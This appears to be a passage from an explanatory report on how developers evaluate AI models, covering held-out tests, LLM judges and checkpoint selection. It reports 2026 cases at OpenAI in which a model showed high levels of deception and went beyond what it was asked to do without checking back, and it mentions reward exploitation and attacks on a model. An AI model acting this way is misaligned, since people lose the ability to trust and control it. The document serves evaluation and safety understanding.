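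Organizers of Kaggle competitions compute the public leaderboard on one part of the test data and use another part only once, for the final ranking. A developer could similarly use an inexpensive language model to compare checkpoints throughout training, then have people judge the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. If a bad final result leads to another training run, that run needs new prompts because the reserved ones are no longer fresh.

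A second judge helps most if it comes from a different model family or was trained on different data. Afrin and Shihab's ensemble analysis applies here too, since comparing judges cannot reveal an error they all share, so agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Disagreement is still a useful warning. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 405B must have reached different verdicts on at least 47% of the attacks against Llama-Nemotron 70B, which would have given a developer good reason to ask people.

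### Decisions at OpenAI in 2026

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether to continue with a model at all. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's internal tests in August could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" hacking capabilities. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later described an alignment evaluation that a model such as Astra must pass before staff can use it internally. (An earlier two-week pause in some Astra training had a different cause. OpenAI attributes it to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

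A clearer example of an evaluation stopping a release came in September, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

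Ray doesn't say whether OpenAI had kept these tests out of training, or whether an exploited reward caused the behaviour. Whether the tests were held out would matter more if the model had passed, because training on a test, or choosing checkpoints by it, tends to make a model look better than it is. The failure is harder to dismiss because it happened despite any such advantage.
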